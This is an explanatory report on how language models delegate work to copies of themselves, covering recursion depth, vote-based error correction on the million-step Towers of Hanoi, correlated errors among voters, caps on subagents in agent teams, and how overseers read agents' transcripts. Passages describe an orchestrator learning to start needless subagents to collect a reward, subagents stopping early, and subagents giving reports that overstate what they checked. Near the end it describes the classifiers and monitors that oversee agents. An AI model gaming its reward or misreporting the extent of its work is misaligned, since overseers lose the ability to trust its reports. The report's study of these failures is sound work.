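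Making more calls did not by itself raise scores. On CTC-Bench, whose tasks include finding contradictions in texts of up to a million tokens, Qwen3.8-27B made 644 calls per question and scored 19.1. After reinforcement learning on shorter tasks, it made 1,630 calls and scored 18.7. RLM-27B made 614 calls and scored 39.8.

These runs all had a cap of 1. To test greater depth, the researchers built chains of four tasks, in which the model had two attempts at each task and had to answer it correctly to unlock the next. RLM-27B solved such tasks 97.5% of the time individually, but it finished only 55.2% of the chains when it worked through a whole chain in one context. The researchers also had the model solve one task and hand the rest to a fresh copy, which did the same, so a complete chain had a depth of 3. When the prompt told RLM-27B to work this way, it finished 47.2% of the chains. When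 it was trained to do so on made-up practice tasks, it finished 77.5%.

The detailed counts suggest that the prompt didn't fail because of the recursion.

| RLM-27B on 2,000 chains | Failed the first task | Solved all four | Share solved, of chains past the first task |
|---|---|---|---|
| One context | 86 | 1,105 | 58% |
| Prompted to hand over | 336 | 945 | 57% |
| Trained to hand over | 114 | 1,550 | 82% |

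With the prompt, the model failed the first task almost four times as often, before it had handed over any work. In the chains that got past the first task, it did about as well as in a single context. The long instructions seem to have interfered with its work on that task. Once the model was trained to hand over work without the instructions, fresh contexts helped a lot.

The same training reduced the share of chains that the original Qwen3.8-27B completed from 19.3% to 9.9%. That model was right only 57.7% of the time on the individual tasks, so clean handovers couldn't make up for its wrong answers. The test's lock also favored depth by checking every answer before the next task began, so a mistake could stop a chain but could never mislead the copies further down. Most real systems don't have such a check.

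### When an extra level helps

*Recursive Agent Optimization* trained a small model to delegate subtasks in a crafting game, where the agent must make an item from parts that it may also have to make. The model trained on recipes with 4 to 6 levels and a depth cap of 6, then was tested on recipes with 7 to 9 levels and a cap of 12. It solved 88% of the test recipes, compared with 20% for a single agent trained on the same recipes, although the single agent had enough context for the whole task. The depth of the model's delegation roughly followed the depth of the recipe.

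On a version of OOLONG made from transcripts of Dungeons & Dragons games, nearly all of a larger model's successful runs went one level deep, though it could go two. Once it had cut a transcript into chunks that a copy of itself could read, there was nothing left to divide. Web research questions needed more depth because each search depends on the last. The recursive agent went 2.9 levels deep on average on questions that a single agent could also solve, and 4 on those that only it could solve. Four was the cap, so a higher one might have let it solve more. However, it was 18 times slower than the single agent on the questions both solved.

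These experiments compare recursion with no recursion, so they don't measure what the second or third level adds. They do show that a poorly chosen reward can cause excessive delegation. When the reward included a bonus for each copy that succeeded, the model learned to start many copies on easy, needless tasks, and its success rate eventually collapsed. Rewarding the share of copies that succeeded avoided this.

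An extra level is worth having when the pieces left by the first split still need several steps of work and the model can reliably write the code and instructions that its helpers depend on. GPT-5 and Qwen3-Coder had the same caps but differed greatly in how reliably they could do this. If a plain call can already answer each piece, another level mostly adds delay and more places to fail. Before raising a cap, developers can test for this by giving a plain model a small sample of the subquestions and checking how many it gets right.

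## A million one-step subtasks checked by voting

Errors add up over a long task, even for current models. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) reports tests of six models on command-line tasks with six segments each. The best model passed each segment about 88% of the time and the worst about 74%, so they completed all six segments in only 47% and 16% of runs. A task with just over a million steps needs some way to catch mistakes, because at 99% accuracy per step, the chance of getting every step right is about 1 in 10^4577.

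Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, divided a task of 1,048,575 steps into the smallest possible pieces and had copies of a model vote on each one. Their system, MAKER, completed every step without an error.

### One move per call

The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes 2^20 − 1 moves. Leading models of the time usually failed beyond five or six disks when they wrote out the whole solution. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) attributes failures on a version of this puzzle to small random errors that accumulate, which is the kind of error that voting can correct.

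In MAKER, an ordinary program runs the process, and each call to a model makes one move. The prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the current position and a complete strategy. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move didn't move it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. The model replies with a move and the resulting position, and the next call starts from there. Leaving out the earlier history helps, because *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models without a thinking phase did worse once their own mistakes were in the context.

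For each step, the program collects replies until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. The required lead is fixed in advance, but the number of calls depends on how much the replies disagree. The depth is only 1, but the whole task takes millions of calls.

The program also discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and asks again. Replies of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about one in 1,000 for shorter ones. In one very long reply, the model tried to move disk 2 out from under disk 1. It then found three legal moves where its instructions promised only one, and argued with itself until it ran out of tokens. Discarding such a reply turns a wrong answer into a missing one, which costs only another call. (The theory of agent networks by Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik (2026), in *On the Reliability of Networks of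 AI Agents*, covers only failures of this milder kind, and leaves out agents that are confidently wrong.)

### Why a small lead is enough

Suppose that each vote is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and that there are only two candidate answers. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer *k* ahead. If it has *j* wrong votes, it has *k* + *j* right ones, so its probability is *p*^(*k*+*j*) × (1 − *p*)^*j*. Now reverse every vote. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer *k* ahead, and its probability is (1 − *p*)^(*k*+*j*) × *p*^*j*. Dividing the first probability by the second gives (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k*, whatever *j* is. Since every winning sequence has a losing counterpart like this, these are also the overall odds that the vote goes the right way. The probability that a step succeeds is therefore

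1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*),

and the probability that *s* steps all succeed is this number to the power *s*. Meyerson and colleagues reach the same formula from the classic problem of a gambler who plays until he is either ruined or ahead by a set amount.

With *p* = 0.99, the odds in favor of the right answer are 99^*k* to 1.

| Required lead *k* | Chance that a step goes wrong | Chance that all 1,048,575 steps succeed | Expected calls |
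|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Practically 0 | 1.0 million |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | Practically 0 | 2.1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% | 3.2 million |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.3 million |

Increasing the lead from three to four adds about a third to the cost and makes success nearly certain. GPT-4.1 mini, the model in the experiment, was right more often than this calculation assumes. At 99.9% accuracy per step, a lead of two would give a 35% chance of success and a lead of three would give 99.9%, which fits the researchers' choice of three for a target of a 95% chance of success.

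Each additional vote in the lead multiplies the odds by 99, so a task 99 times as long needs a lead only one vote larger. The number of votes per step therefore grows with the logarithm of *s*, and the total number of calls grows roughly as *s* log *s*.

The cost rises much faster if each call has to make several moves. A call that makes *m* moves gets them all right with probability *p*^*m*, and one wrong move makes its vote wrong. Meyerson and colleagues assume that the right answer competes only with the most likely wrong one, which has probability (1 − *p*) × *p*^(*m*−1). Together these two answers make up *p*^(*m*−1) of all replies, so the system needs 1/*p*^(*m*−1) calls on average to get a vote for either of them. Each call is *m* times as long, but there are *m* times fewer subtasks, so these effects cancel. At *p* = 0.99, the cost is multiplied by 1.09 for 10 moves per call, 2.7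 for 100 and about 23,000 for 1,000.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to longer calls, because the penalty comes from voting on whole replies. A system could instead compare long replies move by move, and one of the follow-ups below does something similar.

### Errors that were not independent

Before the full run, the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini attempt each of 10,000 sample steps twice, and it got no step wrong both times. They took this as a sign that errors were independent enough. But with an error rate of one in 1,000, independent errors would coincide on only 0.01 steps in 10,000 on average, and the test would probably have found no double errors even if they were 50 times more common than that.

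If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two steps of the full run. But both were wrong on many more when the program accepted long replies and tried to repair badly formatted ones. Discarding those replies removed some of the double errors.

Step 10,241 took 18 votes to decide. The prompt listed the disks on one peg from bottom to top, as 14, 11, 10 and so on down to 2. In some replies, the model read the list backwards, took disk 14 for the top one and moved disk 13 onto it. These replies agreed on the move, but some wrote disk 13 at one end of the list and some at the other, so the program counted them as two different answers. If no reply gave a fourth answer, the right one had between eight and ten of the 18 votes when it won, so the wrong move had about as much support and lost partly because its votes were split. Further sampling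 showed the right answer pulling ahead, so the result wasn't just luck.

Vote counts like these give an overseer an easy way to decide which steps to inspect. Random checks work badly at this scale, since someone who inspects 1,000 steps has about a 0.1% chance of finding a single error among a million. For the Towers of Hanoi, neither method is necessary, because a short program can replay every move. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program can also solve the puzzle outright, but they chose the puzzle to test how reliably a model can carry out a long procedure.

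### A plan supplied in advance

People gave MAKER the right decomposition. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), an announcement from Cognizant, whose lab led the work, describes the result as flawless execution of a known plan. Ought's volunteers had to find both the method and the subquestions themselves, so MAKER's success doesn't show that more workers would have solved the problems they worked on.

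Meyerson and colleagues made a small attempt to remove this limitation, using multiplication problems. One set of calls proposed ways to break a problem into two simpler ones, and another voted on the proposals. The system repeated this to a fixed depth of 5, then voted on the answers too. With enough votes, it solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. This is encouraging, but people already know how to break up a multiplication, and each part has exactly one right answer.

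Voting also requires a way to tell when two answers are the same. In the puzzle, the program compared two lists of numbers. Two good summaries of a medical study would rarely match word for word, so another model would have to judge whether they agree. The formula doesn't account for the mistakes that model could make.

### Steps that a model keeps getting wrong

Voting helps only if *p* is above one half. If a model is right 40% of the time on some step and always makes the same mistake when it is wrong, requiring a lead of three votes reduces its chance of success on that step to 23%, and requiring a lead of ten reduces it to 2%.

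Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found steps like this in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which red and blue checkers start at opposite ends of a row and have to change places by sliding and jumping. With 13 checkers of each color, it takes 195 moves. The prompts again contained a winning strategy, and the models got most moves right almost every time. But on a few moves, OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5.2 were wrong more than half the time, typically because they dropped or added a checker while copying a long run of the same color. Such slips are probably less likely in the Towers of Hanoi because every disk has its own number.

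| Model and checkers per color | Moves | Solved by voting on single moves (%) | Solved by LEAD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, 11 | 143 | 76 | 100 |
| o4-mini, 12 | 168 | 16 | 56 |
| o4-mini, 13 | 195 | 0 | 76 |
| GPT-5.2, 13 | 195 | 20 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2, 14 | 224 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2, 15 | 255 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2, 16 | 288 | 96 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2, 17 | 323 | 0 | 80 |

With voting, GPT-5.2 nearly always solved the puzzle with 16 checkers per color but never solved the shorter one with 15. If small random errors were accumulating, its success rate would have fallen steadily with length. Success depended instead on whether the puzzle contained a move that the model consistently got wrong.

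LEAD, the method in the last column, gives the model more context when votes on a single move disagree. It accepts the move if the votes are unanimous. Otherwise, it has the model write out eight moves at a time, starting from both the current position and the previous one. It keeps only the sequences that agree with the moves already made and takes a vote among them on the disputed move. GPT-5.2 got the hardest move of one puzzle right 50% of the time when it started there, 74% when it started one move earlier and 100% when it started two moves earlier, so the smallest possible subtask was not the most reliable. At larger puzzle sizes, GPT-5.2 also did better when it could choose how many moves to make per call than when it had to make exactly one.

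Because of the extra context, o4-mini used about 7.0 million tokens per solution with LEAD on the puzzle with 13 checkers per color, compared with 1.5 million with plain voting. The method also relies on disagreement between votes to detect problems, but sometimes the votes all agreed on a wrong move. With GPT-5.2 on the largest puzzle, this happened so often in the first 17 votes that Pushkin and Abbé raised the number to 70. An overseer who inspected only the contested steps would have missed these errors too.

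### When more calls lower accuracy

Two years before *LEAD*, Chen, Davis and colleagues found a similar effect across sets of separate questions (*Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, 2024). They repeatedly asked GPT-3.5 to judge 500 factual claims and took its most common answer to each. As the number of calls per claim increased from 2 to 1,000, accuracy rose and then fell.

They attributed this to the mix of easy and hard questions. More votes made the model's most common answer more likely to win. That answer was right on one easy claim, where the model gave it 67% of the time, but wrong on a hard one, where the model gave it 56% of the time and the right answer only 34%. The next table shows the effect for a set of questions with two possible answers each, where the model is right 85% of the time on half the questions and 40% of the time on the other half.

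| Calls per question | Easy half correct (%) | Hard half correct (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 40 | 62.5 |
| 3 | 94 | 35 | 64.6 |
| 5 | 97 | 32 | 64.5 |
| 25 | 100 | 15 | 57.7 |
| 101 | 100 | 2 | 51 |

Accuracy on the easy questions makes nearly all its gains in the first few calls, while accuracy on the hard ones keeps falling, so overall accuracy rises and then falls. If the hard questions are further than the easy ones from an even split between right and wrong answers, overall accuracy falls before it recovers. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) proves that some mixes of questions would make accuracy change direction infinitely often.

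The same thing can happen within a single long task. Suppose a model is right 99% of the time on a million steps, but only 40% on one more. The chance of finishing without an error is about 8% if voting requires a lead of three votes, 16% with four, 12% with five and 2% with ten. In Chen and colleagues' data, a hard question affects only one point among many, but in a chain one hard step can ruin the whole task. MAKER succeeded because none of its million steps was hard in this sense.

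With more than two candidates, the right answer can win a vote without a majority if the wrong answers are scattered. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) shows that as samples are added, voting accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right. In one of its data sets this share was 45%, though the model was right more than half the time on only 20% of questions. On the 55% where the most common answer was wrong, enough extra samples would drive voting accuracy to zero, even as they made it more likely that at least one sample was right.

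### Voters that share a mistake

The obvious remedy is to make the voters more different from each other. Changing the prompts may not be enough. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) describes an attempt to give each copy of a model its own strategy for competition mathematics, such as working backwards, which failed to help. The paper estimates the effective number of votes as

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*),

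where *N* is the number of voters and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. If *ρ* is 0.3, eight votes are worth about 2.6 independent ones.

Using different models looks more promising, and *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) recommends it if the models' errors are largely unrelated. Pushkin and Abbé found that different models struggled with largely different moves. On ordinary questions, however, models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

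More recent results are similar. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 among ten models acting as judges, which makes the ten worth about 3.5 independent judges. By the formula above, a hundred judges with that correlation would be worth 4.6, and adding more would never bring the total to 5. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting couldn't identify which one.

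In a simple model from *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026), adding voters stops helping because all the voters occasionally enter a shared state in which they are much more likely to be wrong. Suppose that nine voters are each wrong 10% of the time, except on one question in 100, where the shared state makes each wrong 90% of the time. The majority is then wrong on about 1.1% of questions, and nearly all of these errors come from the shared state. More voters could eliminate the remaining 0.1%, but would never bring the total below 1%. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a more realistic model fitted to the votes of 28 language models.

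A better way of choosing among the answers helps only if one of them is right. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) describes one test with three agents. In 83.1% of the cases that majority voting got wrong, none of the agents had produced the right answer.

A check against outside evidence can work even when the voters all agree. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of where agents' errors begin, found that 72% of failed runs contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure occurred. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on that evidence. A checker that looked for such contradictions could catch mistakes that further votes would only repeat. But it would need more of the run than a single step, and each MAKER call receives only the previous move and the current position.

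## Agent teams with fixed and learned limits on subagents

In MAKER, people decided how to divide the work before the run began, and each call made one small move. In an *agent team*, a lead agent decides during the task whether to start subagents, how many to start and what to ask them. The lead is a language model with tools such as web search or a command line. Each subagent may take dozens of steps before it reports back, so even a team of five can make hundreds of model calls. Developers limit these teams in several ways, and some now train the lead to choose the width.

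### How a lead agent hands out work

Anthropic's *How we built our multi agent research system*, a post from June 2025, describes the research feature of its Claude models. A lead agent analyzes the user's query and creates subagents that search for different aspects of it in parallel. There are usually three to five subagents, according to *Parallel Subagents Unlock Research Scale*, a summary of the post. The lead saves its plan outside its own context, because the system cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens. The subagents start with broad searches, narrow them down and return what they found, and the lead then looks for gaps. A separate agent handles citations, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent*.

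Coding agents use a similar pattern. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a subagent normally starts with a fresh context. It gets the lead's description of the task, its own instructions and usually the project's standing rules, but it can't see the lead's conversation or the files the lead has read. When it finishes, only its final report returns to the lead. Its searches, test output and failed attempts stay in a separate transcript.

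The lead can also start a *fork*, a subagent that inherits the whole conversation. This suits tasks that need a lot of background. But a fork inherits any mistaken assumptions too, and anything the user has said about the answer they hope for. It therefore lacks the protection that separate contexts provided in the experiments on factored decomposition.

Most of these teams have a clear hierarchy, and some evidence supports this. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, sending a well-defined request and getting back a result. They have trouble when they must work as long-lived peers with their own goals and nobody in charge.

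### Effort rules in the prompt

Anthropic first limited its research system through instructions to the lead agent. Early versions had started as many as 50 subagents for simple queries, so the instructions tie the number of subagents to the difficulty of the question.

| Kind of query | Agents | Tool calls per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a simple fact | 1 | 3–10 |
| Comparing a few things | 2–4 | 10–15 |
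| Complex research | More than 10 | Varies with the division of work |

A comparison can therefore use 20 to 60 tool calls, while a simple fact should take at most ten. The budget is adaptive, so if the lead agent mistakes a disputed question for a simple fact, one agent makes a few searches and stops.

A second failure came from vague delegation. Aktagon's *How We Built Our Multi-Agent Research System* (2026), another summary of the post, gives the example of telling subagents to "research the semiconductor shortage", which led them to duplicate work and leave gaps. One subagent might look into the car-chip crisis of 2021 while two others both investigate current supply chains. The remedy was to give each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and a clear boundary for its task. A cap on width wouldn't have helped, since three subagents can duplicate each other's work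 as easily as ten.

Newer models still need this kind of guidance. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide to its November 2026 model, warns developers that sessions may start more subagents than the task needs. OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, the documentation for a feature that lets developers build such teams, gives them a choice of sample instructions. One forbids the model to start subagents unless the user asks, and another tells it to delegate whenever parallel work would materially improve speed or quality.

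In mid-2026, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, would start subagents only if the user explicitly asked for them. Newer OpenAI documentation describes an "Ultra" setting, available on some accounts, in which the model can delegate on its own initiative. At the other settings, users still have to ask for parallel work.

### Limits enforced by the software

A model can ignore or misread an instruction, so most products also have limits that the surrounding software enforces. The defaults differ a good deal. (Makers change them often; the Codex figures come from June 2026, and the others from July to November.)

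| System | Default depth limit | Default limit on subagents running at once |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 3 | 20 |
| Codex | 1 | 6 agent threads |
| OpenAI's multi-agent feature for developers | None | 3 |
| OpenClaw, an open-source assistant | 5 | 5 children per agent |

OpenAI's *Subagents* explains why Codex stops at one level. With deeper nesting, a broad instruction to delegate can turn into "repeated fan-out", in which every subagent follows the same instruction and starts more subagents. This uses more tokens, takes longer and puts a load on the user's computer. The limit on concurrent threads doesn't fully solve the problem, because deeper trees remain costly and hard to predict.

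Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code doesn't explain the choice of three levels or 20 subagents. It does describe a use for the second level, in which a subagent that reviews code starts a verifier for each problem it finds. The extra level makes sense here because the number of problems is unknown until the review is done.

A limit on how many subagents run at once controls how fast the work gets done but does little to limit how much is done. By default, neither Claude Code nor OpenClaw limits the total number of calls. Claude Code has no limit on the total number of subagents in a session, and if each took five minutes, 20 slots would be enough for 240 subagents an hour. OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* gives defaults of five active children per agent and five levels, which would by themselves allow 3,905 subagents at the same time.

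The result also depends on how the system responds when it reaches a limit. At the depth limit, Claude Code removes the tool for starting subagents, so an ordinary subagent there has to do the work itself. When 20 subagents are already running, an attempt to start another fails, and the error message includes an instruction not to retry. A slot may open a minute later, but by then the model may have done the work itself or left it out. The same request could therefore produce a different tree of subagents depending on how many are already running, which makes it harder for an overseer to reproduce a failure.

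### A thousand agents and one theorem

The largest team in these documents had one lead and 999 helpers. Anthropic had this team write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step (Martin 2026, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*). The agents received 60 statements to prove, the last of which was the theorem itself. They also received a one-sentence sketch of the route, the definitions, and 47 lemmas from an earlier proof. In the prompt, Anthropic told the lead to split up the problem and assign the parts, and told the helpers to expect work from the lead. The team finished in 28.7 hours.

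One of two practical limits on earlier attempts was the capacity of the computer that all the agents shared. It reached that limit at about 100 agents, and more than half of the runs of that size had to stop or restart because it ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. Giving each agent its own small virtual machine removed this limit.

The other was keeping track of the project. In the first attempts at the earlier proof, the agents lost track of what others had done and stopped working together effectively. A platform called Prove2Me solved this by linking every statement to the smaller statements it had been split into and letting agents look up which unproved pieces were ready to work on. The team of 1,000 had only a general-purpose database, where agents claimed tasks, left notes and logged finished work.

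Agents with separate contexts can still share information through a database. If the lead had to read a 500-word report from every helper, one round would come to half a million words, far too much for it to weigh. With a database, each helper can look up only what it needs. But a wrong note can then mislead any agent that reads it, not just the parent. Ought's relay players shared a similar record, a ten-page document, and spent much of their time reading it. A database that agents can search is a considerable improvement on that.

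The comparison with the earlier proof doesn't isolate the effect of team size. Dozens of agents and one researcher took 11 days and about 6 billion output tokens to write the earlier proof, which ran to 13 million lines. The larger team used a third as many tokens and wrote a proof one-seventh as long, but it also ran a newer model and started with 47 lemmas that the first team had proved. Martin calls it a toy experiment. Measuring what the extra agents contributed would require running the same model with the same materials and number of tokens in teams of 10, 100 and 1,000.

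Mathematics in Lean also suits large teams unusually well. Once someone has stated a lemma precisely, a subagent can prove it without knowing how others will use it. Lean rejects bad proofs, so an error wastes some work but doesn't spread to other agents.

### One agent or many for the same number of tokens

Anthropic's research system, a team of agents, used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, while a single agent used about four times as many. The team outperformed a single agent by 90.2% in relative terms on an internal research test. But on another test of hard web searches, Anthropic found that the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. A single agent given as many tokens as the team might have closed much of the gap, so a fair test has to give both the same token budget.

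Information theory gives a reason to expect a single agent to win such a test. According to the data processing inequality, processing a text can't add information about what the text describes, so a lead agent that reads only summaries has at most as much information as one that reads the originals. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning Under Equal Thinking Token Budgets* (2026) builds on this argument. In its experiments with three families of models, single agents matched or beat teams on questions that require several linked facts when both could use the same number of reasoning tokens.

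The argument assumes that the single agent uses everything in its context perfectly, which real models don't. So the paper predicts that teams become competitive when a single agent's context is too long or cluttered for it to use well. This fits the results for recursive language models, where delegation helped most on texts that the model couldn't handle in one piece.

Adding subagents also increases overhead. Suppose a task has a budget of 100,000 tokens and each agent needs 8,000 to read the background. A single agent has 92,000 left for the work. A lead with four subagents uses 40,000 on background, and if instructions and reports take another 12,000, only 48,000 remain. To match the single agent, the team must get almost twice as much work out of each remaining token.

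The broadest comparison of this kind is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (December 2025), which tested 180 configurations with standardized tools and token budgets. It used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In *independent* teams, agents work separately and the system merges their results at the end. In *centralized* teams, a lead assigns the work and collects the results. In *decentralized* teams, agents exchange messages as equals. *Hybrid* teams have a lead, and their workers also message each other.

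| Task | Change from a single agent |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +80.9% with a centralized team |
| Web research | +9.2% with a decentralized team, +0.2% with a centralized one |
| Planning in a crafting game | −39% to −70%, depending on the kind of team |

These are relative changes, so a gain of 80.9% could mean a rise from 40% to about 72%. Financial analysis gains a lot because one agent can study revenue while another studies costs. In the crafting game, each action changes what the player has and can do next. Agents that split such a plan must keep telling each other the current state, and these messages use tokens that a single agent would use for planning.

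Teams also tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. That threshold comes from a statistical fit to the models of 2025, so it is a rough guide at best. But it suggests that a team worth using last year may not be worth using with a better model, at least on the same tasks. A developer would need to repeat the comparison with each new model.

### How errors spread with and without a coordinator

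*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* also measured how far errors spread. Compared with a single agent, independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralized teams 4.4 times. These figures are more useful for comparing the two kinds of team, where the difference is about fourfold, than for comparing either with a single agent. The 17.2 figure can't mean that independent teams failed 17.2 times as often, because single agents failed far more than 6% of the time and 17.2 times that rate would be well above 100%.

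A coordinator can help by catching false findings before they reach the final report. Suppose that four subagents each have an independent 10% chance of returning a false finding, and that any false finding spoils the report. If the system just merges the findings, the report is wrong 34% of the time. A coordinator that catches three out of four false findings reduces this to about 10%.

How many false findings the lead agent catches depends on what it sees. If it reads only a confident summary, it may be unable to tell that a subagent relied on an outdated page. If it catches only one false finding in four, the report is wrong about 27% of the time, which isn't much better than having no coordinator. The lead can also introduce errors. If it misunderstands the question, every subagent will work on the wrong problem, and nothing will look wrong because their results will fit together. Independent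 agents that each received the original question wouldn't all share that mistake.

The 4.4 figure should not reassure an overseer much, because even teams with a lead amplified errors in that study compared with one agent working alone. A lead that reopens some of the sources its subagents relied on should do better, but this rechecking uses up part of the budget that delegation was supposed to save.

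### Training the lead to choose the width

People set all the limits described so far. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, instead trained Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released in January 2026, to decide when to start subagents. Moonshot calls this mode *agent swarm*. The lead agent, or *orchestrator*, can start up to 100 subagents, which together can make up to 1,500 tool calls. At both maximums, each subagent averages 15 calls, about the same as in Anthropic's rule for a comparison.

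Moonshot trained only the orchestrator, using reinforcement learning, which makes behavior that earned a high reward more likely. The subagents are fixed copies of an earlier version of the model, and training treats their replies like the results of any other tool. This avoids the problem of working out which agent was responsible for the result. If the subagents were also learning and the final answer was wrong, it would be hard to tell whether the orchestrator had divided the task badly or a subagent had done its part badly. If the answer was right despite a subagent's poor work, training would reinforce that work.

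Rewarding only the final answer didn't work well, because the orchestrator tended to do everything itself. Moonshot calls this *serial collapse*. It is easy to see why it happens. A model that starts out bad at delegating does worse when it delegates, so training teaches it to stop before it has had a chance to improve. To prevent this, the reward has three parts:

*λ*₁ × (reward for starting subagents) + *λ*₂ × (share of subtasks finished) + (quality of the final result).

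The first part encourages the orchestrator to delegate. On its own, it would also encourage *spurious parallelism*, where the orchestrator starts many subagents just to collect the reward. The second part discourages this, because subagents that never finish lower the share. During training, Moonshot gradually reduces *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ to zero, so that by the end only the quality of the result counts.

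Rewarding the share of subagents that succeed also curbed needless delegation in *Recursive Agent Optimization*. But this reward still encourages the orchestrator to start subagents for trivial jobs, such as looking up a date it already knows, because they nearly always finish. That incentive disappears only in the last stage of training, when the bonuses end.

Moonshot also changed how it counts steps. For each stage, it adds the orchestrator's steps to those of the slowest subagent, then sums these across stages instead of counting every subagent's steps. The total, which Moonshot calls *critical steps*, is the length of the longest chain of work that has to happen in sequence.

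Take a task that requires looking up 60 companies, with one step for each company and two for the orchestrator.

| Division of the 60 lookups | All steps | Critical steps |
|---|---|---|
| Four subagents with 45, 5, 5 and 5 | 62 | 47 |
| Four subagents with 15 each | 62 | 17 |
| Thirty subagents with 2 each | 62 | 4 |
| Sixty subagents with 2 each, so that each lookup happens twice | 122 | 4 |

If training limits the total number of steps, the first three rows count as equal, and the orchestrator does not learn to prefer any of them. If it limits critical steps, the orchestrator learns to divide the work evenly and use many subagents. Extra subagents bring no benefit unless they shorten the longest chain, so this limit also discourages some pointless delegation. But the last two rows count as equal, even though one takes about twice as much work. Critical steps measure waiting time, so limiting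 them does little to reduce token use or the number of transcripts that somebody might want to read.

The swarm was faster and more accurate than the same model working alone. On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, its score rose from 60.6% to 78.4%. On WideSearch, where the task is to fill in a large table of facts, its score rose from 72.7% to 79.0%, and it reached a given level of quality in a third to less than a quarter of the time. These comparisons didn't hold the number of tokens equal, so they don't show that the swarm used its token budget better. They are good evidence that the model learned to divide up this kind of search, which is among the easiest tasks to run in parallel.

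Moonshot then raised the limits to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps in total with Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026. If a run reaches both limits, each subagent averages about 13 steps, slightly fewer than before, so the growth is almost entirely in width.

### Who reads the transcripts

A person overseeing a small team of agents can read everything. Codex by default allows at most six open agent threads, and the user can switch between them while they work. OpenAI's multi-agent feature gives every subagent a path, such as /root/reviewer/tester, that shows which agent started it. Claude Code displays nested subagents as a tree.

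Larger teams soon produce too much text for a person to read. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents that wrote a 100,000-line compiler over nearly 2,000 sessions without active human intervention. At ten minutes per session, reading the transcripts would take about 330 hours, or eight working weeks. Anthropic's team of 1,000 agents produced roughly 2 billion tokens, which would take one person around 50 years to read full-time.

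Other software therefore reads the agents' work. In the Fermat experiment, a classifier checked every shell command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed all the actions afterwards. Lean checked whether the proof was correct, so neither of them had to. An overseer still needs to check that the final statement and the definitions behind it express Fermat's Last Theorem, but these fill a few pages at most, however many agents worked on the proof. Tests can verify the compiler only partly. Carlini could confirm that it builds the Linux kernel for three types of processor, which is strong evidence that it works on that code and weaker evidence that it works on other programs.

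A research report or a code review has no such test, so the overseer depends on what the subagents report. Before the lead reads a subagent's report, Claude Code scans it for text that imitates system messages or mentions permission settings. In one mode, a classifier also reviews the subagent's work and final report. Neither checks whether the report is true. If a subagent reads 18 of 30 files and reports "no security problems found", that sentence may well reach the user unchanged.

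The software does reveal some kinds of unfinished work. When a Claude Code subagent reaches a set maximum number of turns, the output comes back marked as partial, and the lead can tell it to continue. If an error cuts the subagent off, the lead learns that too. These labels depend on the software noticing that something stopped the subagent. They don't cover one that simply decides it has done enough. That matters because Anthropic's guide to Claude Fable 5.2 recommends low effort for fast subagents, and also warns that the model is more likely to stop early at low effort. The guide offers an instruction to counter this, which developers would do well to include in what they send to subagents. (Whether models admit that they ran out of budget is a matter for the section on reasoning models.)

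Depth makes the problem worse, since each level writes a new summary of the one below. If a third-level subagent does mention that it read only 18 files, and each of the three agents above it, including the lead, keeps this caveat 80% of the time, the user sees the caveat only about half the time. With a depth of 1, only the lead rewrites the result, so the user sees the caveat 80% of the time.

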